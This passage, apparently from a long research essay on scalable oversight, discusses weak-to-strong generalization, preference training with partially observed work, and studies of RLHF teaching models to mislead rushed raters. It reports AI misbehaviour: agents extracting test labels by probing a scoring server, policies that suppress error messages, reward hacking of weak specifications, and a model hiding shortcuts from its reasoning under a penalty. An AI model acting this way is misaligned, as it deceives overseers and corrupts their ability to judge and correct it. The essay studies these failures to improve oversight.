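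The students did copy errors. On the preference data, when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR on the preference data and 15 on the language tasks, but picking that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero.

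Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding its frequency fixed. In one test, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, as with the leap-year errors. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random to give the same accuracy, producing errors like the typing slips, the student did much better than its labels.

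Surprisingly, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. The same may not hold with human labellers, because a model pretrained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting people, whereas the students had none predicting what a small model would say. Burns and colleagues list this among the reasons their results may be too optimistic.

### What later work found

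Later theory made the role of error structure more precise. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proved that, under idealised assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, considered several supervisors and a simple, linear student, which inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor to choose, although a limited number of correct labels can.

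Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern in language models. Averaged over 12 model pairs and 15 tasks, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors were at 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels brought the students to 82.5%. The ceiling was 86.3%, so the PGR was about 46%. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's.

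To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right. The students answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they must have drawn on their own knowledge. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, so they had learned from the supervisor too. A comparison of 130 models showed that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a new model will share more of its AI supervisor's mistakes and gain less from the supervisor's labels.

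Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain fine-tuning often left the strong model worse than its supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had been trained on.

Another approach is to discard the bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the weak teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one set of general-knowledge tests, the teacher had 52.6% accuracy and the student had 79.4% before any training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 86.0%, compared with 87.1% for filtered labels and 87.0% for correct ones. Filtered labels therefore worked about as well as correct ones, but the filter had been trained on correct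 labels from a related test, and it worked less well when the format of the questions changed. These results also show how PGR can overstate a method's benefit, because the student would have had a PGR of 78% relative to this teacher with no training at all.

The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also carried over to mathematics and coding data.

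The 0.97 warrants caution. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Both models were also small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

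### Same loss, different protocol

In supervised learning, the loss rewards the model for reproducing a target, and the evaluator supplies that target without having seen any model's output. These two features are easy to confuse, but only the second protects the label from persuasion. Several popular methods keep the loss but let the evaluator see model output before supplying the target.

One of them is fine-tuning on selected samples, in which the model writes many answers, a person or a checker picks the good ones, and the model trains on those. *Agent Q* (2024) describes the last step as standard supervised fine-tuning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) covers both methods with one formula, which reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning when the data are independent of the model and every example has a reward of 1.

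This difference in where the data come from can have large effects. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator keeps 90% of those. Another 5% contain a flaw she never notices, so she keeps all of them. She keeps 30% of the remaining 35%. The model learns to reproduce the mix she kept, and she selects again from its new answers. After ten rounds, about 81% of its answers are correct and 19% contain the flaw she can't see. Accuracy has risen by 21 points, but the undetected flaw is almost four times as common. If she had written the answers herself, the model could have copied her mistakes, but her selection would not have made the model's own mistakes more common.

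Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a classification problem, a standard form of supervised learning. But the evaluator read both answers before choosing, and she could have picked a wrong one because it was well written. If the pairs came from an older model, the new one can't adapt to the evaluator during training, but it can still learn whatever persuaded her.

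A method can also use a preference-style loss without anyone reading the model's answers. In SPIN, which Swamy and colleagues analyse, a human demonstration always wins and the model's own answer always loses. They prove that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning against an answer key is similar in that someone writes the key before the model answers. The model can't change the key, though it may still exploit a sloppy rule for matching answers to it.

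| Method | Style of loss | Model output in the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Supervised | None |
| SPIN | Preference | None |
| RL against a prewritten answer key | Reinforcement | None when the key is written |
| Fine-tuning on selected samples | Supervised | The samples |
| DPO on rated pairs | Supervised | Both answers |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations written with AI help | Supervised | The AI's draft or advice |

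The case in the last row is the hardest to spot. Suppose a labeller asks a model for a draft, corrects two errors, misses a third and submits the result. The third error is now part of the target. The finished dataset looks just like one she wrote alone, but she saw a model's output before she gave her answer. One of the existing methods that Wen and colleagues tuned creates a similar situation on purpose. It uses reinforcement learning to train the strong student to write critiques that help the weak teacher assign labels. The critiques are meant to improve the labels, but they also make the labels depend partly on the student's output.

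### When checking is easier than writing

Developers accept this exposure because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, which is why Irving and colleagues matched reinforcement learning to the complexity class NP. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a person can check a route just by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a model has to know which way to turn at every junction to produce one.

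Swamy and colleagues used this gap to explain why training a language model through a reward model tends to work better in practice than using DPO to train it directly on the same preference data. Developers usually use a reward model, although it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same result if reward models and language models can express the same functions and training finds the optimum.

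To find out why, they trained models to summarise posts using the DPO loss. The offline version learned from the original human comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10–12 points higher. Both versions used the same loss, so it can't explain the difference. More examples don't seem to explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version added almost nothing.

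Their preferred explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the models that score best under some simple rule for judging. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the summary-writing model picked summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the summary-writing model.

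If this explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used two-word summaries, which leave very little to write, and online training added about one point at most. They then scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, and online training added nothing. Checking is no easier than writing in this case because scoring a summary requires the reference, and a model that had the reference could simply copy it. These are good tests of the theory, although we can't tell from GPT-4o's preferences in the main experiments whether the better-liked summaries were also more accurate.

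Other studies fit the same pattern. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter checker beat fine-tuning on answers written by a 120-billion-parameter model on every benchmark. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on outputs that the same checker had scored highly. Reinforcement learning won by 44.0% to 38.3% on a spatial reasoning test, but only by 75.9% to 74.5% on counting. The checker scored model outputs in both cases, so the difference between the two methods comes from how training used the verdicts.

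After training on good demonstrations, a model can gain little from further training with a checker. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a test in which models diagnose failed AI training runs. In a pilot, 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785. Reinforcement learning after supervised training added 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar problems. Most of the remaining errors recurred every time the model tried a question. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same question, so it learns little when they all fail in the same way.

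Even an exact checker can reward the wrong thing if the model chooses what gets checked. *Re:Form* (2025) trained models to write specifications in Dafny, a language in which software can prove that a program meets its specification. With successful proofs as the reward, the smallest model passed 92.8% of the time, but only 20.7% of its specifications met a separate standard of quality. It had probably learned to write specifications that required very little. For example, a specification for a sorting program is easy to satisfy if it only requires the program to return a list, whether or not the list is in order. If a person had written the specification first, the model could not have lowered the standard this way.

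## Preference feedback when part of the work is hidden

In 2017, OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The evaluators watched through a camera, and the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as an agent tricking its evaluators, although the robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching or that there was a camera. Presumably some of its early movements happened to look like grasping, the evaluators preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

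The training method, from Christiano and colleagues, involved collecting fresh comparisons, but these did not help here because each new label contained the same mistake. OpenAI solved the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues for the evaluators.

People who rate language models often see only part of the work too. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model read to produce it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what models learn from preference-based training under these conditions.

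### What the reward model learns

Suppose an AI agent does some work on a computer. A run, s, is everything that happens, on screen or off. Its return, G(s), is how good the run really is by the evaluator's own standards. If she could see two runs in full, the usual assumption is that she would prefer s to s′ with probability

P(s beats s′) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(G(s) − G(s′)))

This is the formula that reward models use, with the returns of whole runs as the scores and an added parameter, β, which sets how reliably she picks the better run. She chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always chooses correctly when it is large. Researchers call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational.

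With enough comparisons, a developer can use the formula in reverse to calculate the difference between two runs' returns from how often the evaluator prefers one to the other. Together, these differences determine G up to a constant, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. So a developer can eventually learn the right behaviour from an evaluator who sees everything, however noisy her choices are.

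Now suppose she sees only a log. The observation function O turns each run into what she sees, O(s), and several different runs may produce the same log. After reading a log o, she gives each possible run a probability, B(s | o), which is her belief. She then judges the log by the average return she expects:

G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

G_obs is the return as it looks to her, and her choices follow the same formula with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen the whole run, so given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs. The developer wanted the policy that maximizes J, the average G.

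The result assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It also carries over to direct preference optimisation.

Since G_obs depends only on the view, two runs that look alike always earn the same reward. The evaluator can't necessarily fix this by being stricter or more lenient. Lang and colleagues prove this with a small abstract example, which could describe an agent asked to back up some files. A real backup usually ends in a success message but occasionally in an error message. A fake backup saves nothing but always ends in the success message, and doing nothing produces the error message. If the evaluator prefers the success message, the fake backup earns the most because it never shows an error, and if the evaluator prefers the error message, doing nothing earns the most. No consistent preference between the two messages makes the real backup the best choice.

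### When hiding an error pays

Their main example is an assistant that sets up a computer to run programs on its graphics card. It first installs the drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a package called CUDA. It earns another 10 points if that installation succeeds, which happens with probability p, and loses 5 points if it fails.

The evaluator reads the log. If the assistant installs CUDA in the ordinary way, the log records whether the installation succeeded or failed. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case the log still records a success but doesn't record a failure. A hidden failure is worth r points less to the evaluator than a logged one.

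A log that mentions only the drivers therefore has two explanations. The assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − r. If h is the probability she gives to a hidden failure, the silent log looks to her as if it were worth

1 − h(5 + r)

A log with a visible CUDA error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error pays when the silent log looks better than that:

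1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the assistant benefits from hiding unless she is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If she hates hidden failures and r = 20, being just over 20% sure is enough to deter the assistant. The success rate p doesn't affect the threshold, because the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails.

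The table gives average returns for p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks one point better, so training selects the policy that hides them. The same reversal appears when an evaluator compares two failed installations, one visible and one hidden. With β = 1, she would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time if she knew what had happened, but judging from the logs, she prefers the hidden one 88% of the time.

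Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator while varying h and r. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. Because the simulated evaluator was built to follow the formula, this is a good check on the algebra but gives no evidence about how suspicious real people are.

Some evidence comes from more realistic systems. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a language model changed a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then wrongly believed that the model had completed a checklist. In another experiment they cite, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned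 to approach the ghost.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe what goes wrong in general, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which the run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over the runs a policy produces gives that policy's Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. The paper then compares the learned policy with the truly best one.

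- Deceptive inflation means that Ē⁺ is higher and the apparent return, J_obs, is higher too.
- Overjustification means that Ē⁻ is lower but the true return, J, is also lower.

Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, and the assistant that hides errors meets it. Its average overestimation error is 1.5 points, compared with zero for the assistant that logs them.

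Overjustification is less intuitive, because lowering the underestimation error gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they lose the time to discuss what to do next, which would have been more useful.

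The CUDA assistant can overjustify too. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is then the best policy, with a return of 1, whereas trying to install CUDA averages −2.5. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. Training therefore selects the ordinary installation, because even a visible failure looks less bad to her than a silent log.

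Being less suspicious doesn't help her either. When the success rate is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it, whatever she believes about silent logs. Hiding errors always looks better to her than stopping because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success.

The central theorem concerns cases where the learned policy isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, whichever of the two errors is zero. Taking averages gives

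Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, the learned policy must have a higher Ē⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower Ē⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

Both can happen together. In another of their examples, an assistant installs Python and can then try to add NumPy, a mathematics library. The ordinary command logs only failures, while a verbose version also logs successes, in a long message that the evaluator would rather not see. The installation succeeds half the time, and the long message carries a penalty of 1 point. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy is installed when the log is silent, the assistant learns not to install it, because it gets credit for a probable success without risking a visible failure. Below 30%, it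 learns to use the verbose command. Training never selects the ordinary command, even though it is the best option in both cases.

If she is 90% sure that silence means success, the assistant that skips NumPy has an average overestimation error of 4.5, compared with zero for the best policy. Its underestimation error is zero, compared with 0.25 for the best policy, because she sometimes doubts that the ordinary command succeeded when it did. The assistant that skips NumPy therefore meets both definitions.

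The theorem is fairly weak because it follows from the bookkeeping above and sets no minimum size for either error. It also doesn't imply that the learned behaviour is worse than it looks. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can use four tools. Two of them leave identical reports but are worth 10 and −100. The other two also leave identical reports and are worth 5 and 3. An evaluator who considers the tools in each pair equally likely values the first kind of report at −45 and the second at 4, so the agent never uses the best tool. If it settles on the tool worth 5, it does slightly better than she thinks. This counts as overjustification because the underestimation error is 1, compared with 55 for the best tool, even though the agent has made no extra effort to justify its behaviour.

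The model also leaves out an important way to mislead people. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent does. But an AI system that manages someone's savings could falsely tell the owner that they are growing. The researchers mention this case and set it aside, although language models can describe their own work at any time.

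### An evaluator who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues point out that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, because she can then work out what a silent log means for this particular agent.

In the same CUDA example, again with p = 0.5 and r = 1, if she knows that the assistant always hides errors, she can infer from a silent log that the installation failed, so h is 1. She values half the runs at 11 and half at −5. The average is 3, which is the true return. If she knows that the assistant always stops after the drivers, h is 0 and she values a silent log at 1, which is also correct. Logging errors still earns 3.5, which is now the highest score.

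The logs contain no more information than before, but her belief is now right on average for each policy, so her overestimates and underestimates cancel out. She could even give correct feedback on a policy without observing any runs, by calculating its expected return.

Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. The policy is a large neural network that changes with each training step, and the evaluator would have to know how it behaves in situations that neither she nor the developer has examined. She would also have to know the environment's true probabilities, such as how often CUDA installations fail on this kind of machine, and if she knew all that, she would hardly need the log.

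The reward model also reflects what she believed when she gave the labels, even if that later stops being true. Suppose she labels logs early in training, when the assistant nearly always stops after the drivers, and she correctly believes that only 10% of silent logs hide a failure. The reward model learns to give a silent log 0.4, well above the −4 it gives a visible error. The assistant then learns to hide errors because that earns a higher reward, so the 10% figure is no longer accurate, but the reward model still gives silent logs 0.4.

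She could correct it by inspecting some machines. If she found hidden failures behind 90% of silent logs and gave new labels, h would rise above 5/6, and logging errors would again get more reward than hiding them. Ratings given after someone has tried to use CUDA would also provide this information, but they have other problems.

### Working back from what she believed

A developer could account for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. If the people watching the robot hand approved because they thought it was grasping the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. The developer can then reward grasping and stop rewarding a hand that hovers in front of the ball.

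Formally, the developer looks for a return function that would explain the evaluator's choices given what she believed about each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four settings of the CUDA and NumPy examples. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four. The version given the evaluator's beliefs learned the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

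It failed in the CUDA setting with p = 0.5 and h = 0.5 because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore show how much she values the two kinds of success on average, but not separately. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and values each at 10. She will make the same choices as if she valued an ordinary success at 0 and a success with errors suppressed at 20. An algorithm that infers the second pair of values will suppress errors every time.

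Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the return function that could come from some reward function and averages to zero under her beliefs about every log. More data of the same kind can't remove it. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the other runs fix all the values. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

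This requires a probability for every possible run given every possible log, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs like that. Someone reading a log may wonder whether CUDA works, but she doesn't assign probabilities to thousands of complete histories of the machine. Lang and Forré therefore describe her beliefs in terms of features, the few properties of a run that she cares about. Each feature has a value to her, and she scores a log by adding up these values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

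Suppose the features are working drivers and a working CUDA installation. One log leaves the evaluator sure that the drivers work and 20% confident that CUDA does, and she scores it 3. Another leaves her sure that the drivers work and 80% confident that CUDA does, and she scores it 9. The increase of 60 percentage points added 6 points to the score, so she values a working CUDA installation at 10 and working drivers at 1. If the developer learns that CUDA was missing from the run behind the second log, that run should get a reward of 1 instead of 9.

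If every log had left her equally sure of both features, her scores would have shown only their total value. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. This holds, for example, if her beliefs vary enough across logs to cover every combination of features that can occur. The same approach applies when she sees everything but can't judge it, as with a long proof she can't check.

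A developer doesn't have a list of the evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré show that a different set will work if it "covers" hers, which roughly means that a linear formula can translate the developer's features into hers consistently with her beliefs about what she sees. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might be rich enough for this, partly because sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models, already use linear maps to turn such representations into features people can understand.

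They describe this as a preliminary proposal, and it leaves the hardest part of the problem open. To correct the score from 9 to 1, the developer needs to know both what the evaluator believed about CUDA and that CUDA was missing. In a toy environment, the program supplies the second fact. In practice, only the agent may have that information, and getting a model to report reliably what it knows is an unsolved problem usually called eliciting latent knowledge.

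### Showing the evaluator more

The obvious remedy is to show the evaluator more of the work. OpenAI did this with the white lines, and in the theory it works completely if she sees everything. Seeing everything takes a lot of her time, so Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few evaluations based on full information with many quicker ones based on logs.

More information doesn't necessarily help, though. In the CUDA example, one extra log line recording that an installation had failed with its error messages suppressed would remove the gap entirely. A silent log would then always mean that the assistant had stopped, and hiding errors would look as bad as it is. Even a thousand extra lines about successful installations would not change the reward for hiding errors. Extra information can also burden the evaluator, as in the NumPy example, where she has to get through verbose log text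 she didn't want.

Developers can also show evaluators the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. This reasoning often reveals things that the finished work doesn't, such as a decision to take a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task properly. An evaluator who reads about the shortcut can withhold approval.

If the reward depends on the model's written reasoning, training changes what the model writes, whereas a camera angle or a log format stays as the developer set it. When training penalizes a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

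Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, including Argon. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

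If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model took without discussing them rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the language of the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. This resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the reasoning looked cleaner while the solutions got worse.

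Google also did a comparable run in which the process that set the reward had no access to the reasoning, and the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than the model's improvement during training, suppressed talk of shortcuts in the other run. However, this is only one pair of small runs, and counting words and features is an imperfect way to detect shortcuts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

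At the start, the model openly discussed almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was an excellent way to find them, which is why developers might want to use the reasoning in this way. Penalising the discussion made the reasoning a less reliable guide to the shortcuts. Rewarding reasoning that sounds careful could cause a similar problem by teaching a model to write at length about checks that add nothing to the answer.

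*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. People or other models can still read the reasoning to look for problems, as long as their findings don't affect the reward. Kenton and colleagues make a similar separation in their debates, where the judge never reads the players' private reasoning.

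Keeping the reward away from the reasoning removes one reason for a model to censor it, but the reasoning may still be incomplete. Even before the penalty could take effect, the reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine. Cheng (2026) adds in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

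## Preference feedback from raters short of time

An evaluator can also miss information she has been given because she doesn't have time to read it. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents a multiple-choice test on passages that average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. Readers without a time limit got 93.5% of the questions right by majority vote. Other readers saw the passage for 40 seconds and then had five seconds to choose an answer. Most of them chose wrongly on half of the questions.

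Paid raters also work under time limits. One rater of Google's Gemini had her limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Raters of Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. CWA, an American communications workers' union, surveyed people who do this kind of work, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

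Raters with a time limit see only the part of the material they get to before the timer runs out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference-based training teaches models to exploit such raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models are now small and old, but the experiment is still useful to work through, partly because other researchers later criticized it in detail.

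### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call "the reward". True correctness is what the developer wants. Human judgement is what people conclude when they check an answer with limited time. The training proxy is the automatic score that stands in for human judgement during reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer matches the one that untimed readers agreed on | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
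| Human judgement | A verdict within 3 minutes, with the passage on screen | A verdict within 10 minutes, with the option of writing and running tests |
| Training proxy | The score from a reward model | The program passes the two easiest tests |

The reading questions came from QuALITY, and each was reduced to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on this task. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on such answers and arguments. The general one learned from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two chatbot answers.

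Both trained models had 7 billion parameters and learned first from demonstrations, then through reinforcement learning against a proxy. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge the answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The 35 evaluators for the reading questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 for the programs were students with Python experience. They didn't know which version of the model had written an answer. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, which gave evaluators a reason to be careful.

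### More approval, no more correct answers

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely moved.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

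The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting. Without this restriction, f could have risen simply because the trained model failed on different questions.

The other columns show where the extra approval came from. An evaluator makes an error when she approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one. It follows that

approval rate + error rate − share correct = 2 × share of answers that are wrong but approved

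With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and evaluators' errors rose by 7.4. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape behaviour, discusses the experiment and reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The share of answers that were wrong but approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were correct and approved rose by only 0.1. If correctness in programming did not change, all of the extra approval there also went to wrong programs. On the same assumption, the task-specific reward model raised approvals of wrong answers by 10.8 points and lowered approvals of correct ones by 4.8. The evaluators judging that model's answers were then wrong more than half the time.

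Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The programming result rests on ten people and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

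A rising error rate doesn't prove that training rewarded persuasion. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correctness, not for convincing anyone. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than before.

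As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval rose much less than it had with the proxies. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the rise in false approval.

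### How the wrong answers changed

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model's arguments often had flaws that were easy to spot. It cited evidence that had nothing to do with its answer, or began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it defended one option throughout, and the evidence it invented or picked selectively looked relevant.

The wrong programs no longer had the obvious mistakes that evaluators tended to look for first. They also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

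Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The same kind of probe works almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained against the two easiest tests.

### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model had the passage when it scored answers during reinforcement learning. The task-specific reward model received only the question, the two options, the answer and the argument. The model being trained received little of the passage, because the code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the cut passages still contained enough information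 to settle the question, it answered no for 86–88% of them.

In the toy model of approval, a gain in accuracy adds (t − f)·Δa to the reward. Cutting the passages pushed Δa towards zero, because the model couldn't find the right answer. Hiding the passage from the reward model brought its own t and f closer together. The model being trained then had little left to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

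The task-specific reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and the general one learned from votes on unrelated prompts. The three-minute limit applied only to people checking the final answers. The experiment therefore shows that arguments optimized to score well with a reward model that can't see the passage also mislead people who have the passage but little time to read it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes, so she has little more information than the reward model.

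Wen and colleagues make a similar point in their reply, which appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never prompted or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. Simulating rushed raters is a reasonable argument for hiding the passage from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer, because raters' lack of time wouldn't stop that model from seeing the passage. The original paper also called its training pipeline standard without mentioning the cuts.

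Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed close to 50%.

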